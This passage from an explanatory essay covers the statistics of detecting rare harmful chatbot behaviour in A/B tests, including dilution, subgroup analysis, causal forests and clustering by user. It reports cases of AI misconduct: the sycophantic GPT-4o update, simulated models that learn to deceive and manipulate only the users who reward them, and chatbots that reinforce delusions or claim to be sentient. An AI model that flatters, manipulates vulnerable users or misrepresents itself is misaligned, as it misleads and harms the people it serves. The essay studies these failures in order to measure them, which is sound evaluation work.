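The effect on an A/B test depends on how common the behavior is. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 85% of conversations that distort their beliefs and to 80% of all others (both figures are invented). If a new version doubles the share of distorting conversations from 0.1% to 0.2%, the overall rate rises by 0.005 percentage points, too little for any realistic test to detect, so the company gets neither a warning nor false encouragement. If the share rises from 5% to 25%, the overall rate rises by a full percentage point. With about 24,000 rated conversations per arm, that increase would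 probably be statistically significant, and the company would mistake it for an improvement. A larger test would make the company more confident in the wrong conclusion.

The thumbs-up rate was below average when users appeared to have acted against their values, for instance by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. This is partly because the researchers often identified such cases by the user's regret. But users who had adopted false beliefs and seemed to act on them gave above-average ratings. Thumbs-up rates are therefore least useful for detecting a chatbot that reinforces delusions.

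The study is observational, so it doesn't establish that a more validating chatbot would earn better ratings. Users choose whether to rate a conversation, and those who do may differ from those who don't. People who go to a chatbot for validation might also rate any reply more generously. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and there is no record of how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. The pattern held within every topic the researchers looked at, so the mix of topics probably doesn't explain it. The classifier also makes errors. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but one level is the difference between mild and moderate.

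Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a system that companies train to predict which reply people would prefer and then use to train chatbots. They wrote 360 prompts that invite disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and selected the replies the model scored highest. This selection barely changed the share of disempowering replies. A company that scored a new chatbot version with such a model before release would therefore learn little about this kind of harm.

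Usage metrics can mislead in the same way. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes a study by OpenAI and MIT in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. Lonely people may use chatbots more, so this doesn't prove that heavy use causes harm. But a company that treats rising use as an improvement would count these people as successes.

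In the worst case, a chatbot harms only the users who reward it for doing so. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) reports simulations of models trained directly on users' ratings. Even when harmful replies could win good ratings from only a very small minority of users, the models could learn to recognize those users and behave badly only with them. The average rating would then rise slightly, and the other users would have no harmful replies to report.

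### Behaviors that nobody counts

If a behavior affects none of the metrics that a company records, the expected difference in those metrics between the arms is zero at any sample size. Unlike cancellation, this is easy to fix once someone thinks to check for the behavior, as long as the company kept the conversations from both arms and can label them.

It can be hard to think of the right behavior to measure. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, though no evaluation score fell. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to look into its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word "goblin" in the check. They found that its use in ChatGPT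 had risen by 175%.

After the launch of GPT-5.4, a second investigation found that 66.7% of goblin mentions came from the 2.5% of ChatGPT replies that used the "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose at the time. On average, a Nerdy reply therefore contained about 78 times as many goblin mentions as one without that personality. OpenAI traced the habit to the Nerdy personality's training, in which a reward tended to give higher scores to answers with creatures in them. The habit then spread to replies without that personality.

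OpenAI compared periods before and after a launch and did not publish the base rate. If, hypothetically, one reply in 10,000 had mentioned goblins before GPT-5.1, an A/B test could have detected a 175% rise with about 96,000 replies per arm. Counting a word doesn't require a classifier. But a goblin in a metaphor is usually harmless, so ratings were unlikely to fall, and nobody had a reason to count the word until someone noticed the goblins.

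A metric can also miss a change because of how it is defined. Xu and Wu found that instruction following fell 3.9 points from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol when measured with a strict automatic checker, but only 0.04 points with a lenient one that forgives surface differences in formatting. A company using only the lenient checker would have concluded that nothing had changed, however many prompts it tested.

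### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

The sycophantic update to GPT-4o is the best-documented case of a harmful change that passed an A/B test. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT each day or week had by then become an important measure inside OpenAI. Engineers made many versions of the update and kept the handful that did best on intelligence and safety evaluations, which OpenAI then tried on some of its users. According to four employees, users preferred the replies from one version, which employees called HH, and were more likely to come back daily.

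HH combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time.

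HH generally did well in offline evaluations, but some of OpenAI's expert testers said that its behavior "felt" slightly off. These testers spend time with each new version, a step OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees told them that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

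OpenAI had to choose whether to trust a few people's impressions or the good results from the evaluations and the A/B test. It launched the update because the users who had tried it liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. ChatGPT then had about 500 million weekly users. Complaints started immediately. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

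The best-supported explanation is that OpenAI was not measuring sycophancy. Its A/B test lacked the right signals, and the checks a model had to pass before deployment did not include a sycophancy evaluation. Its researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but that work had not become part of the release process. A sycophancy evaluation was possible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

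There is also good evidence that the harmful behavior improved the metrics. HH won the A/B test on user preference and daily return, and OpenAI later concluded that it had given too much weight in training to the conversations users liked. It had thus used thumbs-up ratings both to help train the model and to help judge it. A larger A/B test with the same metrics would probably have shown an even clearer win for HH.

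Dilution is a poor explanation for the flattery, which was common enough for users to notice within hours. As calculated earlier, detecting a rise in flattery from 10% to 11% of conversations takes about 14,750 conversations per arm. OpenAI hasn't published the size of its test, but even 0.1% of its weekly users would have been half a million people. Even a small test would very likely have been large enough to detect the increase if it had measured flattery.

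Cancellation may have played a part, since users in the A/B test liked HH but the most vocal users hated it after the launch. The two groups may have wanted different things from the chatbot. Alternatively, people may enjoy flattery for a while and then tire of it, or the unhappy users may have been a small minority who complained loudly. OpenAI hasn't published results by group that would settle this.

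Dilution becomes a serious problem for rarer and more severe effects, such as the reinforcement of delusions. Here too, the first obstacle was a lack of measurement, because OpenAI wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. But adding a classifier to the April test might not have been enough. Williams and colleagues later measured a rate of 3.5 per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.2, and detecting a doubling of that rate takes about 670,000 conversations per arm. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's rate, which may well have been higher, in which case the test would have needed fewer conversations.

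After the incident, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and block launches over behavior problems even when the A/B results looked good. Such evaluations need to measure how sycophantic a model is, not only whether it is worse than the previous version. OpenAI had restored a version from late March, known as GG. It was one of the "last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote at the time had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. If GG was also the control version in the April test, as seems likely, comparing the arms would have shown only how much more HH flattered people than a model that already flattered them too much.

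## Finding a change that affects only some users or topics

A new version of a chatbot can behave as before in most conversations but worse in one language, on one topic, in long conversations or with one kind of user. Statisticians call this a heterogeneous effect. A company that suspects which conversations are affected can test only those, and may need far fewer conversations than if it tested all traffic.

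Rates of bad behavior already vary widely by topic. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe disempowerment potential in about 8% of Claude conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of traffic. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 639,000 conversations from different users, who asked for personal guidance in about 6% of them. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationship guidance made up about 0.7% of all the conversations.

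These are differences in base rates, and a new version's effects won't necessarily follow the same pattern. Anthropic trained its next models on synthetic conversations about relationships, and in its tests those models were less sycophantic on the other guidance topics too. It couldn't say how much of the improvement came from that training.

### Restricting the test to one topic

Take a behavior that occurs in one in 10,000 conversations on every topic. A new version triples the rate in a topic that makes up 1% of traffic, say relationship advice, and changes nothing elsewhere. The overall rate rises from 1 to 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 3 = 1.02 per 10,000, a relative rise of 2%. By the rare-event formula, detecting that with 80% power takes

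7.85 × 2.02 / (0.02² × 0.0001) ≈ 400 million conversations per arm.

Within the topic, the relative rise is 200%, so r is 2 and the test needs

7.85 × 4 / (2² × 0.0001) = 78,500 conversations per arm.

The company has to collect 7.85 million conversations per arm to get 78,500 on the topic, but 7.85 million is still only a fiftieth of 400 million. If the company can easily sort conversations by topic, it has to label the behavior in only those 78,500.

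Testing within the topic requires fewer conversations because it leaves out the cases on other topics. With 7.85 million conversations per arm, the control arm should have about 785 cases and the treatment arm about 801. The standard error of the difference is about 40 cases, so a test on all traffic would detect the 16 extra cases only about 7% of the time. Within the topic, the same 16 cases raise the expected count from 8 to 24.

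The saving therefore depends on the topic's share of the cases. Throughout the table, the topic makes up 1% of traffic, the overall base rate is one in 10,000, and the new version triples the topic's rate.

| Topic's share of all cases before the change | Conversations per arm, testing all traffic | Topic conversations per arm, testing the topic alone | Conversations per arm to collect them |
|---|---|---|---|
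| 1% | 400 million | 78,500 | 7.85 million |
| 10% | 4.3 million | 7,850 | 785,000 |
| 50% | 235,000 | 1,570 | 157,000 |

If half of all cases already occur in the affected topic, restricting the test to that topic reduces the traffic it needs by only a third. Leaving out software conversations that contain almost no cases reduces labeling but barely improves the test's power.

Companies call this kind of restricted comparison a triggered analysis. *Zero to Hero* (2021) explains that users usually enter an A/B test before they reach the feature it changes, and some never reach it. An analyst can estimate the effect among users who reach it, called triggered users, and multiply it by their share of all users to get the overall effect. In the example, the overall effect is two extra cases per million conversations.

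The company must also decide what to count after a user triggers. Counting only conversations on the topic assumes that the change doesn't affect the user's other conversations. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) instead counts everything a user does after triggering, even on days when the user doesn't trigger again. That would suit a chatbot with memory, where bad relationship advice on Monday could affect a conversation about work on Thursday. However, including unaffected conversations brings back some of the noise.

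### Choosing a subgroup that the new version can't influence

A triggered analysis is a fair comparison only if the same conversations would belong to the subgroup under either version. Athey and Imbens (2015), in *Recursive Partitioning for Heterogeneous Causal Effects*, require the features defining a subgroup to be "known not to be affected by the treatment". The first user message qualifies, because the user writes it before seeing any reply. The account's language and the user's history from before the test also qualify.

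Even a first message is sure to be unaffected by the new version only in the user's first conversation after assignment. If the new version gives more flattering advice about relationships, some users will return for more, adding relationship conversations to the treatment arm from the users who like flattery most. To include later conversations, the company can define the subgroup by what users talked about in the month before the test.

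Comparing only long conversations can mislead, even for problems that seem to develop over many turns, because the new version may change how many conversations become long. Suppose each arm has a million conversations and the old version behaves badly in 100 of them, all among the 100,000 that run past 20 turns. The new version also behaves badly in 100 long conversations, but it causes another 100,000 harmless conversations to run past 20 turns. Among long conversations, the rate is 10 per 10,000 in the control arm and 5 per 10,000 in the treatment arm, so the new version seems to have halved the problem even though the number of bad conversations is the same. If the new version had instead doubled that number to 200, the rate among long conversations would be 10 per 10,000 in both arms, and the comparison would hide the increase.

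Selecting conversations by later user messages causes the same problem, because what users write depends on what the chatbot has just told them. For example, Anthropic found sycophancy in 18% of the guidance conversations in which users pushed back against Claude and in 9% of the others, so a company might test only conversations with pushback. Suppose 200 of 1,000 users push back against the old version, which is sycophantic to 36 of them (18%) and to 72 of the other 800 (9%). The new version is sycophantic to 100 of those 200 users by agreeing with them immediately, so they don't push back. If it is also sycophantic to 18 of the remaining 100 and still to 72 of the other 800, the rate after pushback is 18% for both versions, but the total across all 1,000 conversations has risen from 108 cases to 190.

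The company should instead divide by all the conversations it randomized. In the example about length, 100 per million of all conversations in each arm are both long and bad, and that rate would double if the new version doubled the harm. For pushback, the company should count sycophancy anywhere in the conversation. If it counted only sycophancy after pushback, the number would fall from 36 to 18 even though the chatbot got worse.

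A later event can safely define the subgroup if the two versions behave identically until it happens. For example, the Claude Code bug of March 2026 took effect only after a session had been idle for more than an hour. An A/B test of that change could have compared sessions from each user's first such pause onward. Later pauses would be less safe to use as the starting point, because a user who had encountered the bug might leave fewer sessions idle. This approach doesn't help with a new model, which can differ from the old one in its first reply.

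Companies can partly check the assumption. *Network experimentation at scale* (2020) describes testing whether the assigned version affects who enters the subgroup, and restricting the analysis to the subgroup only if the test detects no effect. In the running example, each arm should have about 78,500 conversations on the topic, and a gap of more than about 780 would be a warning. Equal counts don't rule out a problem, because the new version could draw some users into the subgroup and keep an equal number out.

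### Testing whether the effect differs between groups

A triggered analysis can show that relationship advice got worse, but not whether it got worse by more than other topics did. The company needs that comparison to decide whether to fix one topic or withdraw the whole version. An interaction test estimates the effect on relationship advice and the effect on other topics, then tests the difference between the two estimates.

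A significant effect in one group but not in another is weak evidence that the effects differ, because this often happens when they are identical. Suppose a test has 80% power for the overall effect, and the effect is the same in two equally large groups. Testing each group alone uses half the data and has only about 51% power, so exactly one of the two results will be significant about half the time. Brookes, Whitely and colleagues (2004), in *Subgroup analyses in randomized trials*, found a significant effect in only one subgroup in 7% to 64% of their simulations, depending on the design of the trial. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting randomized trials, advises authors to test whether the effects differ and to state which subgroups they chose in advance.

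Interaction tests need a lot of data. Gelman (2018), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, derives the number from the standard errors. Let N be the total number of conversations, split equally between the arms and between two groups, and let σ be the standard deviation of the outcome in a single conversation. The average effect is the difference between two means of N/2 conversations each, so its standard error is

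√( σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2) ) = 2σ/√N

The interaction is the effect in one group minus the effect in the other. It involves four means of N/4 conversations each, and its standard error is

√( 4 × σ²/(N/4) ) = 4σ/√N

When users or topics are split into two equal groups, the standard error of the interaction (the difference between the change's effects in the two groups) is twice that of the average effect. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so detecting an interaction as large as the average effect takes four times as many conversations. If the interaction is half as large, the standard error must be halved again, which takes 16 times as many conversations in total.

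The table shows this for a new version that raises the rate of flattery by six percentage points on average. The last column assumes the company planned the test for 80% power to detect that average effect.

| Rise in each of the two groups | Interaction ÷ average effect | Sample needed for the interaction | Power of the original test for the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 12 points | 2 | the same | 80% |
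| 3 and 9 points | 1 | 4 times as large | 29% |
| 4.5 and 7.5 points | 1/2 | 16 times as large | 10% |
| 5.4 and 6.6 points | 1/5 | 100 times as large | 5% |

Brookes and colleagues also report 29% power to detect an interaction as large as the overall effect, and a need for four times the sample. The top row matches the rule of thumb in *Design considerations in a clinical trial of a cognitive behavioural intervention* that an interaction about twice the size of the main effect requires no larger sample.

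Gelman calculates that at 10% power, estimates of an interaction that reach significance are on average more than three times its true size. The factor of 16 depends on his assumption that a typical interaction is half the size of the main effect. He calls this a useful starting point and accepts that some interactions are larger. The assumption seems most appropriate when a company searches many groups with no reason to expect a big difference in any of them.

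The multipliers also hold only when the groups are equally large. If one group makes up a share s of the traffic and the variance is similar in both groups, the standard error of the interaction is 1/√(s(1 − s)) times that of the average effect. This factor is 2 when s is one half and about 10 when s is 1%.

This matters little in the running example because the effect in the topic is 100 times the average effect. The interaction test needs about 79,000 topic conversations per arm, only slightly more than the triggered analysis. But suppose the new version doubled the behavior's rate in the topic and raised it by 50% everywhere else. Detecting the overall rise would take about 770,000 conversations per arm. Showing that the rate rose more in the topic than elsewhere would take 950,000 conversations on the topic alone, or 95 million in all.

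The company also has to decide whether to compare topics by rate ratio or by absolute increase. Suppose a new version doubles a behavior from 1 to 2 per 10,000 software conversations and from 10 to 20 per 10,000 relationship conversations. The rate ratio is 2 for both topics, so there is no interaction on the ratio scale, but the absolute increase is ten times as large in relationship conversations. The ratio is more useful for finding out whether the model changed differently on one topic, and the absolute increase is more useful for finding out where most of the extra harm occurs.

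### Searching for affected groups

Often the company doesn't know which topic to test. It can split the traffic by topic, language, account age and other features and look for the part where the arms differ most, but some part will look bad by chance.

Suppose the new version changes nothing, and there are 100 equally large topics with about eight cases each per arm. The worst-looking topic will typically have about ten more cases in the treatment arm than in the control arm, such as 13 against 3, which would look as if the behavior had quadrupled. Testing many subgroups calls for a stricter significance threshold, but that alone doesn't correct the exaggerated estimate.

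Athey and Imbens's causal tree automates the search. The algorithm splits the conversations in two, such as English against other languages, choosing a split that makes the estimated effects in the two parts differ as much as possible, allowing for noise. It then splits each part again, and the final parts are called leaves. To avoid exaggerating the effects, it uses one half of the data to choose the splits and the other half to estimate the effect in each leaf, which Athey and Imbens call "honest" estimation. A topic that looked bad only by chance in the first half should show no difference, on average, in the second.

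Wager and Athey (2015), in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*, average many such trees, each grown on a random part of the data. The resulting causal forest estimates an effect for every combination of features. They prove that, under certain conditions, the estimates approach the true effects as the sample grows and have valid confidence intervals.

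Holding out data weakens the search. If the company in the running example has 7.85 million conversations per arm and searches half of them, the affected topic should have about 4 cases in the control arm and 12 in the treatment arm, an excess of eight. The largest excess among the 99 unaffected topics will typically be about seven by chance alone, so the affected topic would rank first only about half the time.

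In *Honesty in Causal Forests*, Hou and Fernández-Loría (2025) used 7,500 benchmark datasets to compare honest forests, which hold out data, with forests that use all the data for both steps. Honest forests sometimes needed up to 27% more data to predict individual effects as accurately. The gap was largest when effects varied a lot and the data were good enough to reveal that variation. Honesty worked reasonably well when the differences were small or hard to detect, as they usually are for rare behaviors. A company that wants to announce that a particular topic got worse also has a stronger reason to hold out data than one that only wants good predictions on average, because it needs an unbiased estimate for that topic.

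Honesty doesn't prevent the algorithm from creating tiny leaves. Cattaneo, Klusowski and Yu (2025), in *Accuracy Limits of Causal Trees for Individualized Treatment Effects*, prove that standard splitting rules often split off a very small group at the edge of the data, even when the effect is the same for everyone. The estimate for that group is very noisy, even though the average error over all groups can be small. Some guarantees for causal forests avoid the problem by assuming that every split leaves at least a fixed share of the data on each side, which the standard rules don't ensure.

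The obvious fix is to set a minimum leaf size, which has to be large for rare behaviors. Detecting a tripling from one in 10,000 takes about 78,500 conversations per arm in a leaf. Leaves that large could combine a small affected topic with unaffected ones, which would dilute the effect again.

Common methods for finding affected subgroups did poorly in simulations with few events. Rigdon, Baiocchi and Basu (2018), in *Preventing false discovery of heterogeneous treatment effect subgroups in randomized trials*, simulated a heart disease trial with 6,000 patients, about 5% to 7% of whom had an event. When no subgroups existed, a causal forest led to 24 false ones and logistic regression to 448. When four real subgroups existed, both methods found only false ones. The researchers' own method, which first matches similar patients across the arms, found all four and no false ones, but missed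 both real subgroups in a trial of 200 patients.

This evidence is limited because Rigdon and colleagues generated only one trial per scenario. They also used an extra tree to turn the forest's estimates into subgroups, which may reflect noise in the estimates rather than real differences. Still, their trial had about 360 events, while the running example has only about 32 cases in the affected topic.

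Research on rare outcomes seldom covers rates as low as those of chatbot misbehavior. *Policy Learning with Rare Outcomes* (Hatamyar and Kreif, 2023) simulated outcomes with rates of 2% to 6% in samples of up to 5,000 people. Causal forests did consistently well compared with the alternatives. If an outcome occurred in one of every 10,000 people, a sample of 5,000 would contain half a case on average, too little for any algorithm to learn much from.

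Causal forests can require much more data than the original trial, even for an outcome that everyone has. Aktary, Lalani and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Forests in Practice*, used one to look for differences in how food coupons affected the diet scores of 263 people. In their simulations, a sample of that size had 40% power to detect a five-point difference in effect between people with more and less education, and 80% power would have required 1,050 people.

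A search is therefore most useful for suggesting where to look next. The company can choose the few topics where a change seems most likely and run a triggered analysis of each on new users, with a sample large enough to detect the smallest change it cares about.

### How many users a change harmed

Even a perfect estimate of the average effect in every group would not show how many users a change harmed, because each conversation runs under only one version of the chatbot.

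Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, works out what an experiment can establish about the fraction negatively affected, which he defines as the share of people who would have a good outcome under the old version and a bad one under the new. If half of users have a good outcome in each arm, the average effect is zero, but the change may have affected nobody, or it may have harmed half the users and helped the other half. If each user's two outcomes were independent, it would have harmed a quarter of them.

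More data can't settle the matter, but it can establish limits. Let p₀ and p₁ be the rates of the bad outcome under the old and new versions in a group of similar users. Rewritten for a bad outcome, Kallus's bounds are

lower bound = average over groups of max(p₁ − p₀, 0)

upper bound = average over groups of min(p₁, 1 − p₀)

The lower bound assumes as much overlap as possible between the two versions' failures, so only the excess under the new version counts as harm. The upper bound assumes as little overlap as possible. These are the tightest bounds that the data allow. In the running example, the lower bound is 2 conversations per million and the upper bound is 102 per million, which is every bad conversation under the new version. Because the behavior is rare, the number harmed must be a small share of traffic, but anywhere from 2% to 100% of the bad conversations could be new harm.

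Dividing the data by user group or topic can reveal harm that doesn't show up in the average. Suppose the new version still triples the rate in the topic but lowers it by about 2% everywhere else, so that the overall rate doesn't change. The lower bound on the share of conversations harmed is zero when calculated from the overall rate, but it is again two per million when calculated by topic, which proves that the change harmed some conversations.

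Kallus found such a case in data from an experiment with job counseling in France. Replacing private counselors with public ones would have slightly raised the share of people who found work within six months. The lower bound on the share harmed was zero when Kallus ignored the participants' characteristics, but the bound and its confidence limit were both above zero when Kallus included them. So some people would have found work with a private counselor but not with a public one, though no one could identify them individually from the data.

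The two bounds are equal if the old version never shows the behavior in a group, because every bad conversation there under the new version is then new harm. Otherwise, the randomness of chatbot replies complicates the idea of an individual effect. Even if a company replaced a model with an identical copy, some conversations that would have gone well would go badly, and about as many that would have gone badly would go well. If the replies were independent, the fraction harmed would be close to the upper bound. The lower bound is therefore more useful for chatbots, since it counts only groups in which the rate of bad conversations rose.

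## Counting turns, conversations or users

A company assigns users to the arms of an A/B test, but it usually counts conversations or turns. Each user contributes many of them, and a user whose delusion the chatbot has reinforced once is far more likely than other users to have it reinforced again. A million conversations therefore contain less information than a million independent ones, which is what the sample-size formula assumes. A company that ignores this will often see differences that don't exist.

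Bakshy and Eckles (2013), in *Uncertainty in Online Experiments with Dependent Data*, measured the problem at Facebook by running hundreds of A/A tests, in which both groups get the same version, on how often users clicked on search results. When they treated every view of a result as independent, tests on two weeks of data gave a false alarm nearly half the time instead of 5%.

### The design effect

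Suppose every user has m conversations, and let ρ be the correlation between the outcomes of two conversations by the same user. The variance of the measured rate is then larger than it would be for independent conversations, by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The factor is 1 when a user's conversations are independent (ρ = 0) and m when they all turn out the same way (ρ = 1), because the company then has effectively one observation per user. With 20 conversations per user and a ρ of 0.05, the factor is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, so the test needs 1.95 times the sample. Detecting a doubling from one in 10,000 then takes about 460,000 conversations per arm instead of 235,000. If the company analyzes the conversations as if they were independent, its false-alarm rate is 16% instead of 5%.

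For a rare behavior, a correlation of 0.05 between a user's conversations means a strong tendency to recur. If one conversation shows the behavior, the chance that any other conversation by that user shows it too is roughly ρ, which here is 5%, or 500 times the base rate.

The formula assumes that all users are equally active, which Deng, Knoblich and Lu (2018), in *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics*, call unrealistic. Bakshy and Eckles use a measure that allows for differences. If user i has nᵢ of the N conversations in an arm, m in the formula becomes

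ν = Σnᵢ² / N

ν is the number of conversations per user, averaged over conversations instead of users, so heavy users count for more. If half of users have two conversations and half have 38, the mean is still 20, but ν is 36.2 and the design effect rises to 2.76. In the Facebook data, ν was 18.5 for ads, 20.3 for the news feed and 35.5 for search.

### When a few users produce most of the cases

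Even this version assumes ρ is the same for everyone, but some users are far more prone to a behavior than others. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran classifiers for emotional cues, such as pet names, on the conversations of about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Most users rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers, but a small number triggered them in more than half of their conversations. The cues aren't harms in themselves, but harms that grow out of emotional attachment may also be concentrated in a small number of users.

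In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analyzed 391,562 messages from the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages. If chatbots wrote about half of all the messages, that is an average of about 2,200 such messages per person. The researchers chose these extreme cases because of the harm, so the sample doesn't measure how common such users are.

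In a test with a million conversations per arm, a behavior that occurs in one in 10,000 conversations has 100 expected cases per arm. Suppose that in each arm five users account for 16 cases each and another 20 users for one each. For a rare behavior, the design effect is approximately the sum of the squared case counts per user divided by the total number of cases, which here is (5 × 16² + 20) / 100 = 13. Detecting a doubling in the number of affected users by counting cases would therefore take 13 times as many conversations, about 3.1 million per arm instead of 235,000.

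Random assignment splits the ten heavy users unevenly between the two arms about three times in four. If six land in one arm and four in the other, and the other cases divide equally, the arms have 116 and 84 cases. The gap of 32 exceeds the rule-of-thumb threshold of 28 and looks significant. If the two versions are identical, it is a false alarm, caused by one heavy user landing in one arm instead of the other.

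Assigning each conversation to an arm separately would mostly solve this, because each heavy user's cases would be spread over both arms. But the same person would then use both versions. If the chatbot remembers earlier conversations, what one version told the user could affect the other version's replies, and the company couldn't attribute a harm that develops over several conversations to either version. Random assignment by user is usually worth the loss of power.

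### Analyzing the test by user

The simplest remedy is to record, for each user, whether the behavior occurred in any of their conversations during the test. Because users are independent, or nearly so, the ordinary formula and exact tests apply with users in place of conversations. In the example, the control arm has 25 affected users. The test therefore has about 80% power if the new version doubles that number, since the formula requires about 24 affected users in the control arm. With the same data, a correct test on the number of cases would have only about 36% power.

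The yes-or-no outcome doesn't measure repetition, however. If the new version doubled the number of bad conversations for the five heavy users and changed nothing for anyone else, the number of affected users would still be 25. A company that cares about repetition can also record whether each user encountered the behavior at least, for example, five times, which still gives one answer per user.

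To compare rates per conversation or per turn, the company needs standard errors clustered by user. These add up each user's deviations from the average before squaring them, so that 16 cases from one person count as one large deviation instead of 16 small ones. The delta method, which approximates the variance of a ratio from the variances of its parts, does the same job. Let Sᵢ be user i's number of cases and Nᵢ the number of conversations, with K users in the arm. The rate is R = ΣSᵢ / ΣNᵢ, and Deng and colleagues give its variance as

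Var(R) ≈ [σ_S² − 2Rσ_SN + R²σ_N²] / (K × μ_N²)

where σ_S² and σ_N² are the variances of S and N across users, σ_SN is their covariance, and μ_N is the mean number of conversations per user. When R is tiny, the last two terms in the bracket usually hardly matter, and the standard error is about √(ΣSᵢ²) divided by the number of conversations. In the example, that is √1,300 / 1,000,000, or 3.6 per 100,000 conversations, on a rate of 10 per 100,000. Treating the conversations as independent would give 1.0.

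Deng and colleagues tested the delta method on simulated data with 1,000 groups of very different sizes. The actual standard deviation of the estimated rate was 0.0090. The delta method gave an average estimate of 0.0091, while the calculation that assumed independence gave 0.0052.

The bootstrap reaches a similar result without a formula. It gives each user a random weight, applies that weight to all of the user's conversations, recalculates the difference between the arms, and repeats this hundreds of times. The spread of these differences estimates the standard error. In Bakshy and Eckles's A/A tests, this user-level bootstrap had about the right false-alarm rate.

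It did worse in their simulations when individual ads performed differently under the two versions, even though the average effect was zero. In one plausible setting, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 87.5% of the time. The chatbot equivalent of a widely shown ad might be a prompt that thousands of people copy from social media. If the new version handles that prompt badly, the test will record thousands of failures that all come from one prompt.

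These standard errors are all unreliable when a few users account for most of the cases, because the difference between the arms then doesn't follow a bell curve. A permutation test is safer. It randomly reassigns whole users to the arms many times and counts how often the gap is at least as large as the observed one.

### Which question each unit answers

The choice of unit also decides what the test measures. Suppose a new version makes conversations longer, with the following invented results.

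| | Old version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users assigned | 100,000 | 100,000 | none |
| Turns | 1,000,000 | 1,500,000 | +50% |
| Bad turns | 100 | 120 | +20% |
| Bad turns per 100,000 turns | 10 | 8 | −20% |
| Users with at least one bad turn | 60 | 45 | −25% |

Under the new version, each reply is less likely to be bad, and fewer people receive a bad one. But there are more bad replies in total, and the people who receive them get an average of 2.7 each instead of 1.7. Whether this is an improvement depends on the behavior. A single set of instructions for self-harm may do great damage, so the number of people who receive any matters most. Reinforcing a delusion probably does more harm with repetition, so the new version could be worse for that behavior.

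When conversations are the unit counted, the rate of bad behavior depends on their length. If one turn in 10,000 is bad and conversations grow from 10 turns to 20, the share with at least one bad turn rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, even though the replies are no worse. Phang and colleagues note a related bias in their own data. Because one flagged message is enough to flag a conversation, longer conversations are more likely to be flagged by mistake.

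Long conversations can also be part of the harm. Moore and colleagues found that messages expressing romantic interest or friendship tended to come before substantially longer stretches of conversation. They couldn't tell whether such messages kept people talking or long conversations produced them. If the messages keep people talking, a version that writes more of them also adds harmless turns to the denominator, which makes its rate per turn look better.

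The number of users assigned is the only possible denominator that the new version cannot affect. A company should therefore base its decision on the share of assigned users affected and the number of bad turns per assigned user. The rate per turn is still useful to engineers who want to know how the model itself changed.

When labeling is expensive and traffic is plentiful, a team can label one random conversation from each of many users, which removes the design effect. But a user with two conversations then counts as much as a user with 200, so the result is an average over users instead of conversations. In Deng and colleagues' simulation, a method that weighted all groups equally estimated a rate of 0.547 when the rate over all observations was 0.667.

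### Why extra days are worth less than extra users

Running a test for longer mostly adds conversations from people who are already in it. *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) describes a website with 100 users who visit daily and 100 who visit on half of all days. A one-day test reaches about 150 people, two-thirds of them heavy users. A second day adds another 150 visits but only about 25 new people.

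The design effect grows as each user has more conversations. In the Facebook data, ν rose almost linearly with the number of days. If the same users each have 20 conversations per week and ρ is 0.05, a one-week test provides as much information as about 10 independent conversations per user, and a four-week test as much as about 16. No matter how long the test runs, the limit is 1/ρ, or 20. Testing four times as many users would provide four times as much information.

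In *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) described a more extreme case at Microsoft, where the confidence interval for the percentage change in sessions per user barely narrowed over 31 days. Differences between users grew as fast as the extra data reduced the noise. They concluded that such metrics need more users per day. Tests of yes-or-no outcomes usually gain power with time, however, because more users have a chance to be affected.

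A very short test also overrepresents heavy users. If the new version mainly harms them, the test will overestimate the average harm per user across everyone who uses the chatbot. Wang and colleagues show that this bias typically shrinks only in inverse proportion to the length of the test, so doubling the length halves it.

### Harms that take weeks to develop

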